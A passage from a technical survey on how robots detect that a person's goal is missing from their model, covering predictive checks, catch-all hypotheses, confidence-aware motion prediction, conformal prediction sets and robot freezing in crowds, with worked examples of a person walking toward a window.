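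The designer has to choose the straw model before seeing the data, because anyone who has seen the data can write down a model that predicts it exactly. Like the choice of statistic, the choice of straw model affects what the test can detect. The random walker from the earlier comparison makes the six steps only 1.55 times as probable as A does, which is little evidence against A. A better straw model is a person with a favorite direction, equally likely to be any of the four, who steps in that direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. This model makes the six steps 26.8 times as probable as A does. If the goal were A, the chance of a ratio at least that high would be at most 1/26.8, or about 0.037.

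A later paper, *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction*, describes an algorithm that builds a straw model automatically from an annotated network.

Laskey also considers how to distinguish a failed model from a rare case that the model covers. She suggests looking for further evidence of the rare explanation. Suppose the robot's list includes the west wall with a prior of only 0.001, and the rest is split equally between A and B. The west wall's posterior is about 10 percent after six steps and 86 percent after twelve. As evidence accumulates, a rare goal on the list can become the most probable, and the misfit then disappears, whereas the misfit keeps growing if the goal is missing from the list.

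### Recognizing that someone has given up a goal

Geib and Goldman (2003) applied this kind of model checking to plan recognition in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*. They addressed cases where a person starts on a goal and then drops it. A recognizer that fails to detect this accumulates plans that nobody intends to complete. A patent application, *Recognition plan/goal abandonment* (2003), describes what appears to be the same method in detail.

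The recognizer keeps a pending set of all the actions the person could take next in the plans already under way. A complete treatment would consider, after each action, every combination of goals the person might have dropped. With $n$ goals there are $2^n$ combinations, and the recognizer would also need the probability that a person abandons each goal. The application avoids this by assuming that the person has dropped nothing and checking for evidence that this assumption is wrong.

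A low probability for all the observations together would be one such sign, but it would not show which goal to remove. The application therefore uses a separate statistic for each goal $g$, the probability that none of the actions from time $s$ to time $t$ contributes to $g$ if the person is still pursuing it:

$$P(\text{notContrib}(g,s,t)) = \prod_{i=s}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{m_{g,i}}{|PS_i|}\right)$$

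Here $|PS_i|$ is the number of actions in the pending set at time $i$, and $m_{g,i}$ is the number of those that contribute to $g$. The formula assumes the person is equally likely to choose any pending action.

In the application's example, a person can reach one goal by doing $a$, $b$ and $c$ in order, and another by doing $g$. The observer sees $a$, $b$, $g$, $g$, so the person has the first goal once and the second goal twice. After $b$, the pending set holds $c$ and two copies of $g$, so the chance of not seeing $c$ next is 2/3. After the first $g$, one copy of $g$ is left and the chance is 1/2. The statistic for the first goal is therefore $2/3 \times 1/2 = 1/3$, which is too high to conclude that the person has given up that goal.

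When the statistic falls below a threshold the user sets, the recognizer treats the goal as abandoned and removes its actions from the pending set. In the application's theoretical curves, the statistic drops below 0.05 after five actions that don't contribute to the goal if one of two pending actions would contribute, and after 29 if one of ten would. The recognizer therefore takes longer to detect an abandoned goal when many other actions are pending.

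Geib (2007), in a second application also titled *Recognition plan/goal abandonment*, applies the same test to stored computer logs. These methods need a library of plans. *Detecting commitment abandonment by monitoring sub optimal steps* instead checks for steps that are not part of an efficient plan, and reports detecting abandonment in nearly all cases.

Abandonment differs from a missing goal because the abandoned goal was on the list. But the two problems overlap when the statistic is low for every goal the person had started on. The person is then doing something else, and if nothing in the library explains it, the observer has reason to suspect that the list is incomplete.

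### When to raise the alarm

All these methods need a threshold, and a robot that checks repeatedly has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the robot checks each new block of six steps and raises an alarm if the person takes at most one step north. Someone heading for a distant north wall has an 8 percent chance of setting off the alarm in each block, and a 57 percent chance of setting it off at least once in ten blocks. With the rule of five or more steps west, the chance is only 1.5 percent over ten blocks, but it rises to 14 percent over a hundred. If the robot instead recomputes the tail probability for the whole walk after every step and keeps the threshold fixed, a false alarm is certain on a long enough walk.

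The ratio from Laskey's theorem avoids this problem. Statisticians call such a ratio an e-value, a nonnegative number whose average is at most one when the model is right. Her theorem covers a single look at the evidence, and Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, extends it to continual checking. If the goal is A, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent, no matter how long the robot watches or how often it checks.

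To cover the whole list, the robot divides the straw model's likelihood by that of the best listed goal. This ratio is never higher than the ratio for the true goal, so the 1 percent limit holds whichever listed goal is true. For the person walking to the window, who repeats the six-step pattern, the straw model with a favorite direction gives these results:

| Alarm threshold | Highest chance of a false alarm | Step at which the alarm sounds |
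|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 percent | 6 |
| 100 | 1 percent | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 percent | 9 |

A much stricter threshold delays the alarm by only a few steps here, because each step west multiplies the ratio by about 3.6. But the limits on false alarms hold only if the step probabilities are right. If a person heading for the north wall walks less directly than those probabilities imply, false alarms can occur more often than the limits allow.

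An e-value computed from the start of the walk is slow to detect a change of course. Suppose a person takes ten steps north and then turns west toward the window, and the straw model is a person who favors west. Each step north multiplies the ratio by about 0.19, so it is close to zero by the turn, and the person has to take 17 steps west before it passes 100. The cumulative sum method, from industrial quality control, solves this by resetting the ratio to one whenever it falls below one. With the reset, the robot raises the alarm after only four steps west.

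Resetting removes the limit on the total chance of a false alarm. With a threshold of 100, a person heading for the north wall sets off a false alarm after at least 100 steps on average, and is certain to set one off eventually. A robot that shares a room with people all day would need a much higher threshold, or a response that does little harm when the alarm is false.

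## Giving "none of these" a probability of its own

A predictive check is a separate step after Bayes' rule. The alternative is to add an entry to the list for every goal not on it, which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. Bayes' rule can then shift probability from all the named goals to this entry.

Like any other hypothesis, the catch-all needs a prior and a likelihood. Suppose the robot gives it a prior of 5 percent and splits the rest equally, so that the north wall (A) and the east wall (B) have 0.475 each. If $\tau$ is the catch-all's prior, $x$ its likelihood and $L$ the average likelihood of the listed goals, then

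$$P(\text{catch-all} \mid \text{steps}) = \frac{\tau x}{\tau x + (1-\tau)L}$$

The robot knows everything on the right-hand side except $x$. "Some other goal" doesn't specify a destination, so the robot can't use it to calculate the probability of a step west. After the six steps, the catch-all's posterior is 0 if $x$ is 0 and 0.9985 if $x$ is 1, so the prior alone barely constrains it.

### The missing likelihood

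Statisticians argued about this gap at a forum whose proceedings came out in 1962, and Barnard (2015), *The “catch-all” factor*, contains a transcript. Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, held that anyone can complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of the data given "something else" is vague, but thought the idea workable as long as one honestly believes that "something else" is improbable. George Barnard asked what the probability is that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Nobody knows that probability, and we can't apply Bayes' rule without it.

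Dennis Lindley saw no difficulty, because he took a posterior to describe only the hypotheses that someone has suggested, assuming that one of them is true. On this reading, the robot's original 0.9975 for the north wall is correct, but it only applies if the person is heading for one of the two walls. Barnard replied that posteriors from different lists of hypotheses can't be compared, because each depends on a different condition. His objection matters for a robot that acts whenever a probability passes some threshold, since the threshold means something different for each list.

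The philosopher Abner Shimony made the catch-all part of a theory of scientific reasoning in 1970. The theory's central rule, which Shimony restates in *Vindication*, is that every seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough to give it a chance of acceptance. The catch-all leaves room for hypotheses not yet proposed. According to Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), Shimony's view allows the catch-all a fairly high prior, because science is difficult and the successful theory is often one that nobody had thought of at the time.

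Salmon accepts this reasoning about the prior but calls the likelihood "totally intractable". The catch-all includes theories that future scientists will discover. Some of them would predict today's evidence with certainty, but we can't infer from this how probable the evidence is under all of them together. He therefore compares only the listed theories, using the ratio of their posteriors, from which the catch-all cancels out. This helps a scientist choose between two rival theories, but it doesn't help the robot, which was misled by its ratio of 403 to 1 in favor of the north wall.

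### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, build the catch-all into a formal system called open-minded Bayesianism. In one version, the catch-all's prior $\tau$ and likelihood $x$ stay in every formula as symbols without values. In another, the reasoner leaves them out and treats every probability as conditional on the current list of hypotheses. They recommend a combination in which the reasoner works within the list until someone proposes a new hypothesis, then takes the new hypothesis's prior out of the catch-all's prior and recalculates.

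Their example is a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20 percent chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive. If she started with equal priors, she is now almost certain the kitchen is careless, although five positives had a probability of only 0.00032 under that hypothesis. She then considers that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If she gives contamination the same prior as a careless kitchen, it is now 3,125 times as probable.

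Like the robot, the inspector starts with a posterior near one and a tiny likelihood. But Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the decision of when to look for a third hypothesis outside their model, and they accept that its probabilities hold only on the assumption that the truth is on the list.

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, object that it is unclear what a purely symbolic probability means. They also prove that the combined version can fail to learn the truth even after the true hypothesis is on the list. This can happen when people endlessly add new hypotheses that each fit the past perfectly and then predict badly. For example, a colleague might keep proposing that the person meant to take exactly the steps already seen. Even if each proposal gets a smaller prior than the last, its perfect fit to a long enough past can outweigh that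 small prior.

Sterkenburg and de Heide repair this by giving a new hypothesis the same likelihood for past data as the reasoner's own predictions had. Its posterior then starts out equal to its prior, and it can gain support only from later observations. With this rule, the reasoner's predictions of the next observation converge on the true probabilities once the true hypothesis is on the list. The drawback is that old evidence no longer supports a new hypothesis, so the inspector could not count her five positive tests in favor of contaminated strips and would have to run more. They also leave open when to add a hypothesis, and suggest that a formal test of misfit might decide this. Open-minded Bayesianism may therefore still need something like a predictive check.

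### A model of movement without a goal

A robot builder has an easier problem than a philosopher of science. Nobody can describe the theories of the next century, but people cross a room in familiar ways even when their destination is unknown. The builder can therefore replace $x$ with the probability that a goal-free model of movement assigns to the observed steps.

The simplest such model is the random walker from earlier. In a better one, people tend to keep their direction. The first step is random, and after that the person repeats the previous step with probability 0.7 and takes each of the other three with probability 0.1. The path west, west, west, north, west, west then has probability $0.25 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.7$, or 0.00086, compared with 0.00024 for random walking and 0.00016 for goal A.

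The table shows the catch-all's posterior probability if the person repeats the same six steps, starting from a prior of 5 percent. The last row uses the previous section's model with a favorite direction.

| What the catch-all predicts | After 6 steps | After 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random steps | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Keeping the previous direction | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| One favorite direction for the whole walk | 0.74 | 0.997 |

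The catch-all first passes 0.9 at step 9 with the direction-keeping model and at step 56 with random steps. Random walking is a poor description of someone heading somewhere, so its probability rises very slowly relative to that of the north wall. The favorite-direction model does best because a single step north is one slip under that model, whereas under the direction-keeping model it involves two changes of direction, one to the north and one back to the west.

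The prior matters less than the model here. If the robot gives the catch-all a prior probability of only 1 percent, the direction-keeping version's probability passes 0.9 at step 14 instead of step 9.

A more specific model can also miss more kinds of behavior. Suppose the person is heading for the southwest corner and alternates between west and south. This walk leads away from both walls, but it changes direction at every step. After six steps, the probability of the direction-keeping catch-all has fallen from 0.05 to 0.04, while that of the random one has risen to 0.82. Averaging the likelihoods of the two models guards against this. With equal weights, the catch-all's probability reaches 0.69 on the walk to the corner, and 0.27 and then 0.82 on the walk to the window. The average is always at least half the likelihood of the better model, so averaging loses little compared with using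 the better model alone.

More surprisingly, the robot can make the opposite error and favor the catch-all when the person's goal is on the list. If the person walks straight to the north wall, exactly as goal A requires, the probability of the direction-keeping catch-all still rises to 0.16 after six steps and 0.49 after twelve, and it passes 0.9 at step 21. This happens because, with $\beta = 1$, the robot's model of someone heading north gives each step north a probability of only 0.53, while the direction-keeping model gives each further step north a probability of 0.7.

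The listed goals therefore need a model of movement at least as good as the catch-all's. With $\beta = 3$, twelve steps straight north leave the catch-all's probability at 0.002, and the six steps toward the window raise it to 0.998. But a stricter model also makes an ordinary detour look more like a missing goal.

### Flagging whatever matches no known plan

Some plan recognizers detect unlisted behavior without giving it a probability. In *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka describe a surveillance system whose plan library contains only normal behavior. After each observation, the system keeps only the plans consistent with everything seen so far. If no plans are left, it flags the behavior as anomalous. The system is fast because it does not rank the plans.

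For people walking, the system learns its library from recorded paths. It divides the floor into squares and stores each path as a sequence of squares. Two people rarely follow exactly the same line, so the designer widens each square until it overlaps its neighbors. Too little overlap causes false alarms, and too much makes the system miss abnormal paths.

In the first experiment, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka took walks from CAVIAR, a public set of surveillance videos, and added random errors like those a camera tracker makes. They made 300 paths, of which 100 followed a normal curve, 100 curved differently toward the end, and 100 turned back. They built the library from noisy versions of the normal path. The system flagged every abnormal path and no normal ones when the squares were 55 centimeters wide and the overlap setting was between 11 and 15.

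These scores don't reflect when the alarm came. With a setting of 16, the system flagged 1 percent of people before the two curved paths separated and another 1 percent too late. In a separate test on the U-turn, it had caught every case by about 2.5 seconds after the turn.

All 300 paths were noisy copies of three, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how the system would handle more varied movement. A second dataset, with 164 normal paths from a commercial tracker, gives a better idea of the false alarm rate. The researchers repeatedly trained the system on about nine tenths of these paths and tested it on the rest. On average, it wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of the test paths. It also caught a U-turn and a person who stood still for too long, but these were single cases.

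The method assumes that the library covers all normal behavior. If it doesn't, a person with a harmless new goal sets off the same alarm as an intruder. The method also needs plans that rule out some behavior. The noisily rational model gives every step some probability, so the robot would never remove either wall from its list, however far west the person walked. Finally, the method gives only a yes or no answer, and Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka point out that there is no generally accepted way to measure how badly behavior fails to match a library.

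### Catch-all or predictive check

A predictive check needs a statistic and a threshold, but no prior for the missing goal and no model of how people pursue it. The catch-all needs that prior and model, but it gives the robot a probability to weigh against possible losses. The second part of the surveillance system shows why this is useful. In one example, a passenger in an airport bends down, and the system assigns a probability of 0.6 to picking something up and 0.4 to putting something down. Leaving a bag behind could be dangerous, so putting something down has a loss of 10 and an expected loss of 4, while picking something up has a loss of 0. The system therefore prioritizes the less probable explanation. Similarly, a catch-all probability of 0.36 may be enough reason for a robot not to block the window.

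Laskey's straw model becomes a catch-all once the observer gives it a prior, and the limit on false alarms still applies. With a prior of 5 percent, the catch-all can reach a probability of 0.9 only if the walk is at least 85.5 times as probable under it as under the person's true listed goal. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 85.5, or about 1.2 percent. The limit does not hold for the person who walks straight to the north wall, because the model with $\beta = 1$ predicts a less direct walk.

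Both methods miss behavior that their designer did not think to look for. On the zigzag walk to the southwest corner, the probability of the direction-keeping catch-all falls, and the check that counts the most steps in any one direction other than toward the goal also misses the mismatch, with a tail probability of 0.19. A check that counts steps toward the goal detects it, because the person takes none toward either wall, which has a probability of 0.01 under each goal. A robot can run this check alongside the catch-all. If the walk fails the check while the catch-all's probability stays low, the listed goals don't explain the walk, and the goal-free model doesn't describe it well either.

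## Widening predictions when the human model fits badly

A catch-all hypothesis requires the designer to describe how people move when their goal is unknown. A robot can also handle poorly fitting behavior without such a description. It keeps its list of goals but relies on the list less when a person's behavior fits badly, so it predicts a wider range of future positions and stays farther away.

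Fisac and colleagues developed this approach for a small quadcopter, a four-rotor drone, in a room where a person is walking. In their example, the quadcopter flies at up to 0.25 meters per second and the person walks at about 1 meter per second. The quadcopter is too slow to dodge at the last moment, so it has to plan around where the person will be a few seconds later.

### Estimating model confidence

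The robot's estimate of $\beta$, its model confidence, falls when a person's steps are improbable under every listed goal, for example when she walks around spilled coffee that the robot can't detect.

The robot considers every combination of a value of $\beta$ and a candidate goal $G$, and updates them all by Bayes' rule after each action:

$$b_{t+1}(\beta, G) = \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, G, \beta)\; b_t(\beta, G)}{\sum_{\beta', G'} P(a_t \mid s_t, G', \beta')\; b_t(\beta', G')}$$

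Here $b_t(\beta, G)$ is the probability of the combination before the action $a_t$, and the likelihood comes from the noisily rational model. Summing over the goals gives the probability of each $\beta$, and summing over $\beta$ gives the posterior probability of each goal.

In principle $\beta$ can be any non-negative number, but the robot has to update its estimate quickly enough to keep up with the person. Fisac and colleagues found that about ten values, spaced on a logarithmic scale, worked much better than one fixed value. If there are too many combinations of $\beta$ and the other unknowns to track, the robot can use a single best estimate of the others and update only $\beta$. It can then re-estimate the others when $\beta$ drops.

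The fit can also change during a walk, so the robot has to discount old evidence. It does this by moving its probabilities slightly back toward their starting values between updates. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, gives a formula for this smoothing:

$$b'(\beta) = (1-\varepsilon)\, b(\beta) + \varepsilon\, b_0(\beta)$$

where $b_0$ is the prior and $\varepsilon$ is the assumed chance that $\beta$ has been drawn afresh since the last step.

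Smoothing lets the robot detect a change of course sooner. Suppose the robot considers only the north wall as a goal, with $\beta$ either 0 or 1 and equally probable at first. The person takes 20 steps north and then turns west toward the window. Without smoothing, $\beta = 0$ becomes the more probable value only at the 64th step west. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this happens at the ninth. The drawback is that the robot never becomes fully confident, since the probability of $\beta = 0$ stays above 2 percent even if the person keeps walking north.

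### From confidence to a map of the room

To predict where the person will be, the robot starts from their current position and spreads the probability over the cells they could step to, using the action probabilities for one value of $\beta$ and one goal. It repeats this for each future moment. It then averages the results over all combinations of $\beta$ and goal, weighting each by its current probability, to get a map of where the person may be at each moment. The probability forms a narrow band toward the goal when $\beta$ is high and spreads in all directions when $\beta$ is low.

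The planner rejects any point on a path where the chance of a collision is above 1 percent. A collision means the quadcopter is inside a square 0.3 meters wide centered on the person. The planner enlarges this square by the greatest distance the quadcopter could drift from its planned path, which a method called FaSTrack computes in advance.

The 1 percent limit applies to each moment, not the whole flight. To calculate the exact risk for the flight, the robot would have to consider every path the person might take. Treating the moments as independent would be much too pessimistic, because the estimated total would approach certainty as the time steps got shorter. Fisac and colleagues estimate the risk for the whole path as the highest risk at any single moment. They acknowledge that this is optimistic, because a path with a 1 percent risk at each of three moments has a total risk of between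 1 and 3 percent. They rely on constant replanning to compensate.

Even the risk at a single moment is correct only if the person moves as the noisily rational model describes, with a goal and a $\beta$ that the robot considers. The method also assumes the person does not react to the robot and the robot measures positions accurately. The journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), describes the paths as collision-free with the chosen probability only "to a good approximation".

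### The wider forecast for the two walls

The robot watching the person walk to the window can use the same method. Suppose $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the north wall (A) and the east wall (B) are also equally likely. After the six steps, the probability that $\beta = 0$ is 0.76. The posterior probability of A is 0.62, compared with 0.9975 when $\beta$ was fixed at 1.

The robot has correctly recognized that its model fits badly, but its forecast of the next step is still poor:

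| Next step | Forecast with $\beta$ fixed at 1 | Forecast with $\beta$ inferred |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| East | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| South | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| West | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The person has gone west five times out of six, yet north is still the most probable next step, and east is as probable as west. The probability of a step west can't rise above 0.25 however long the person keeps walking west, because random movement is the only alternative to the two walls. Setting $\beta = 0$ is the same as using the random-walking catch-all from the previous section with a prior of 50 percent instead of 5 percent. The catch-all with a favorite direction raises the probability of another step west to 0.57, even with a prior of only 5 percent.

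A wider forecast gives the person's true path more probability, but it does the same for other paths. Suppose the person repeats the same six steps and ends up five cells west and one cell north of their current position. The robot gives that cell a probability of 0.09 percent with $\beta$ fixed and 0.13 percent with $\beta$ inferred, both far below the 1 percent limit. If the robot instead adds up the probability over the three-by-three square of cells around that position, the total is 0.95 percent with $\beta$ fixed and 1.3 percent with $\beta$ inferred. The second total is just over the limit, so the robot would avoid the square, but it would also avoid the matching square on the east side.

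As with the self-modulating formula, an option-preservation penalty based on the new posterior would still give the window no weight.

### Tests with recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues used motion capture to record 48 walks by 16 people. They replayed each walk while a simulated quadcopter flew to its own target. They compared the adaptive robot with two robots that kept $\beta$ fixed, one at 0.05 (low confidence) and one at 10 (high confidence).

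| Setting | Closest distance to the person | Adaptive robot's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal, clear floor | Similar for all three robots | No clear disadvantage |
| Known goal, coffee spill the robot can't see | Largest for the adaptive robot | Shorter than both others |
| Two listed goals, then one unlisted | Similar for all three robots | Several seconds shorter than both others |

The spill setting gives the best evidence for the method, since the adaptive robot was both safer and faster there. In the third setting, people walked in a triangle to two listed goals and then back to their starting point, which was not on the robot's list. Fisac and colleagues conclude that inferring $\beta$ makes paths safer and more efficient with unlisted goals too, but their results support only the claim about efficiency. The distance measure is also blunt here, because it records only the closest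 approach of the whole walk, which may have occurred on the way to a listed goal.

Replaying recorded walks gives all three robots the same human behavior, which makes the comparison fair. But the recorded people could not step aside or stop when the simulated quadcopter came close. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter around a walking person, as a demonstration.

### Forecasts made of sets

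A more cautious robot could avoid the forward reachable set, which is every place the person could reach in the time available. This set doesn't depend on a list of goals, so a missing goal can't make it wrong, but it often takes up so much of the room that the robot can't get anywhere. The probability map includes it as a special case. Bajcsy points out that if the collision limit is zero and $\beta$ is finite, the robot has to avoid the whole set.

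Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, propose a method in between. At each step, the robot discards any human action whose probability is below a threshold $\delta$, treats the rest as equally possible, and works out every position the person could reach with them. It also updates its posterior along each imagined path, so an action's probability can cross the threshold later on.

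In an example from Bansal and colleagues, the robot's model includes two possible goals for a person, who instead walks to a third point midway between them. The usual Bayesian forecast gives too little probability to the area straight ahead of the person, so the simulated robot collides with the person. The set-based forecast includes that area because a step straight ahead is fairly likely under both modeled goals, so the robot avoids the person. The researchers report the same result with a real wheeled robot and a human participant.

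The person walking to the window could be in any of 49 cells after six more steps. The table shows how many of these cells the robot would avoid with each method if it checks one cell at a time.

| Forecast | Cells avoided | Includes the cell the person reaches |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ fixed at 1, limit of 1 percent | 20 | No |
| $\beta$ inferred, limit of 1 percent | 26 | No |
| Likely actions only, $\beta$ fixed at 1, $\delta = 0.1$ | 29 | Yes |
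| Forward reachable set | 49 | Yes |

The set-based forecast covers the right cell with little downside. A step west has a probability of 0.196, so it counts as likely, and the forecast includes five of them in a row even though that sequence is improbable. But the result depends on the threshold. With $\delta = 0.2$, only steps north count as likely, and the forecast shrinks to a single cell six steps to the north.

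The guarantee from Bansal and colleagues requires that every action at least $\delta$ likely given the person's true behavior also be at least $\delta$ likely under the robot's current beliefs. When this holds, the set contains every position the person can reach through such actions. If the person heads for the window as the noisily rational model with $\beta = 1$ describes, a step south has a true probability of 0.197, but the robot assigns it only 0.07. The condition therefore fails at $\delta = 0.1$, although the six steps in the example happen to stay inside the set. At $\delta = 0.07$ the condition holds, but then all four directions count as likely and the robot has to avoid all 49 cells.

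The same mathematics can show how long a robot needs to regain confidence. In one example, the robot starts out 90 percent sure that a person is moving at random, but the person is walking nearly straight. Bansal and colleagues calculate that the robot needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90 percent sure of the truth, depending on how informative the person's steps are.

### When people respond to the robot

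The methods so far assume that people ignore the robot. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption for self-driving cars in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*. They model two drivers as players in a game in which one leads and the other adapts. The robot car infers which role the human driver has and a value of $\beta$ (0.1, 1 or 20), which measures how well the game describes the driver.

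A safety monitor uses this estimate. It computes the situations in which the robot car could no longer avoid a crash if the other driver did the worst possible thing, and it takes over the controls when the car reaches the edge of this danger zone. Tian and colleagues shrink the zone by ignoring maneuvers to which the model assigns very low probability. If $\beta$ is low for both roles, the model assigns nearly all maneuvers about the same probability, so the monitor again guards against everything the other driver could do.

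The simulations covered 20 interactions with each kind of driver. At a roundabout, when the driver behaved as modeled, the monitor's override rate fell from 23.3 with the full worst-case zone to 4.7 with the new one. When a distracted driver ignored the robot, the rates were nearly equal, at 42.1 and 41.7. There were no collisions in either case. Without $\beta$, the monitor kept relying on the game model, and 25 percent of the interactions with the distracted driver ended in a collision.

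Tian and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping $\beta$ but using a model in which drivers ignore the robot. There were no collisions, but the override rate was 24.7 even with cooperative drivers, about the same as with no model of the driver. Confidence stayed low because the drivers kept reacting to the robot, which the model did not account for. A robot can therefore lose confidence in its list of goals because people make room for it, even when their goals are on the list.

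Model confidence also works with predictors trained on data. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies it to Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts traffic. In one simulated scene, a driver pulls out past a stop sign while the surrounding cars stay put, and the network wrongly predicts that the driver will wait too. With model confidence, the approaching robot car detects the danger 47.8 meters before the stop line. Without it, the car detects the danger at 5.83 meters and crashes despite braking as hard as it can. This is a single scene, but it shows that the method can help when the wrong assumption is learned by a network rather than written in a list.

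### Setting the width from past errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the width of a forecast without any model of goals. A conformal prediction set contains the true outcome with at least a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses such sets to predict the positions of a person's joints. For someone walking, the simplest version has four steps:

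1. Use any predictor to forecast positions in, for example, 99 recorded walks.
2. Measure the distance between each forecast and the person's actual position.
3. Take the 90th smallest of these 99 errors as the radius.
4. Draw a circle with this radius around each new forecast.

The 90 percent guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, since larger errors make the circle larger. But it assumes that the new walk is exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means it comes from the same mix of people and conditions. The 90 percent figure is also an average over that mix, so it isn't guaranteed for each kind of person.

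Someone whose goal is missing from the robot's candidates can easily fall outside the circle. Suppose all the recorded people were heading for the north wall and moved as the robot's model describes. The robot forecasts that a person will be three cells farther north after six steps. With enough records, the circle that covers 90 percent of cases has a radius of 3 cells. The person walking to the window ends up 5.4 cells from the forecast.

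Adaptive versions change the radius as errors come in. In a simple one, each miss adds 0.9 cells and each success subtracts 0.1, so the radius settles where about 10 percent of forecasts miss. If the robot makes one forecast every six steps and the person keeps repeating the same pattern, the radius grows from 3 to 5.7 cells after three misses, or 18 steps, and the circle then covers the person. Its area is now 3.6 times as large, and its center is still north of the person.

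Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, use a more elaborate rule of this kind for a robot that walks through crowds. They prove a limit on how often the robot comes too close to people. In the long run, the share of such moments is at most the chosen error rate plus the share of moments when the robot misses a nearby person or can't find any action that passes its safety check. The proof doesn't require people to behave the same way over time, which helps when goals may be missing. However, the limit applies only to the long-run average, so the robot could make all its errors with the one person whose goal is not on the list. In a dense crowd, the robot may also often have no action that passes, which would make the limit too high to be useful.

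The robot's own movements can also break the guarantee. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) explains that a new plan changes how people walk, so errors recorded under the old plan no longer apply. Its method simulates how people would respond to each new plan and recomputes the sets, so the guarantee depends on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones. In a simulation from *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), a pedestrian moves away from the robot, but the predictor deliberately omits this reaction. The share of paths that stayed inside fixed sets fell to almost zero. The planner was more efficient with these sets, so a designer who looked only at efficiency would have preferred them.

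Two papers report smaller shortfalls. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) aims for 99 percent safety but falls slightly short because the robot estimates its safety margin with a neural network. Its method also performs worse when people behave differently from those in the recorded data it relies on. In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026), the robot trims its prediction sets so that it can still move, and the trimmed sets lose the 90 percent guarantee. Coverage can drop below 90 percent for a while when conditions change, which is when the robot most needs the sets.

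### Robots that freeze

The main objection to wider forecasts is that they can leave the robot unable to find a safe path. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem, after Trautman and Krause's 2010 work on dense crowds.

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) runs the method of Fisac and colleagues on a graphics processor, fast enough to update the forecast for one person 125 times per second. Lu and colleagues tested it with up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 meters. With several people, the forecasts filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues fixed this by assuming that people who are standing still won't suddenly move fast. This frees up space but adds another assumption that a person can violate. Even with wide forecasts, the robot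 had some near misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and to mismatch between the model and the people.

Guo and colleagues measured how much caution hinders a robot in simulated crowds, with ten trials per condition. One planner they tested treats adaptive conformal sets as areas the robot must never enter. Against a flow of eight people, this planner took 102 seconds on average and never reached its goal within the time limit, while CoCoNav averaged 39 seconds and reached the goal in 90 percent of the trials.

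CoCoNav avoids freezing by separating planning from checking. It first plans a path with penalties for entering the sets, so a solution always exists, and then checks the path against the sets. If the path fails, the robot tries a few prepared maneuvers, such as slowing down or turning while braking. If none of these passes, it brakes and records that it could not certify any action. In a separate test with eight people moving in all directions, a planner that came close to forbidding the sets took 47 seconds and kept an average minimum distance of 0.65 meters. Planning with penalties alone took 27 seconds and kept 0.52 meters. Adding the check took 29 seconds and kept 0.56 meters, so the check recovered only part of the lost distance.

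The faster planners were not clearly safer. In the same crowd, the planner with strict conformal sets had a collision rate of 10 percent and reached its goal in 20 percent of the trials. The CoCoNav planner always reached its goal, but its collision rate was 20 percent. With so few trials, the difference in collision rates could easily be due to chance.

Some of the caution is also unnecessary, because surprising movements aren't always dangerous. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) gives the example of a pedestrian who steps aside for the robot. This departs from the forecast but leaves more free space, so a robot that widens its margins after every error would respond wrongly. The paper proposes estimating how strongly each pedestrian reacts to the robot and adjusting the robot's path accordingly.

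Freezing is also a problem for a robot that is trying not to obstruct anyone. If the robot carrying the crate stops in the west half of the room because it can't find a safe path, it may be standing between the person and the window.

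## Telling a missing goal from a noisy or mistaken person

A failed predictive check, a high catch-all probability or a low $\beta$ can have many causes besides a missing goal, and the right fix depends on the cause. Adding goals to the list helps if the person wants something unlisted, but not if a camera is faulty.

### Rival causes of the same alarm

The table lists the main alternatives to a missing goal, with an observation that would help to separate each from it.

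| Cause | What the robot would see if this were the cause |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise | A second sensor disagrees about the steps |
| Wandering or careless movement | The deviations point in all directions, and the person makes little headway |
| False belief | The person arrives, searches, and then heads somewhere else |
| Unseen obstacle | The person returns to a listed route after passing it, and other people detour at the same spot |
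| Habit or preference | The same person took similar routes to listed goals on earlier days |
| Switched or combined goals | Each stretch of the walk fits some listed goal |
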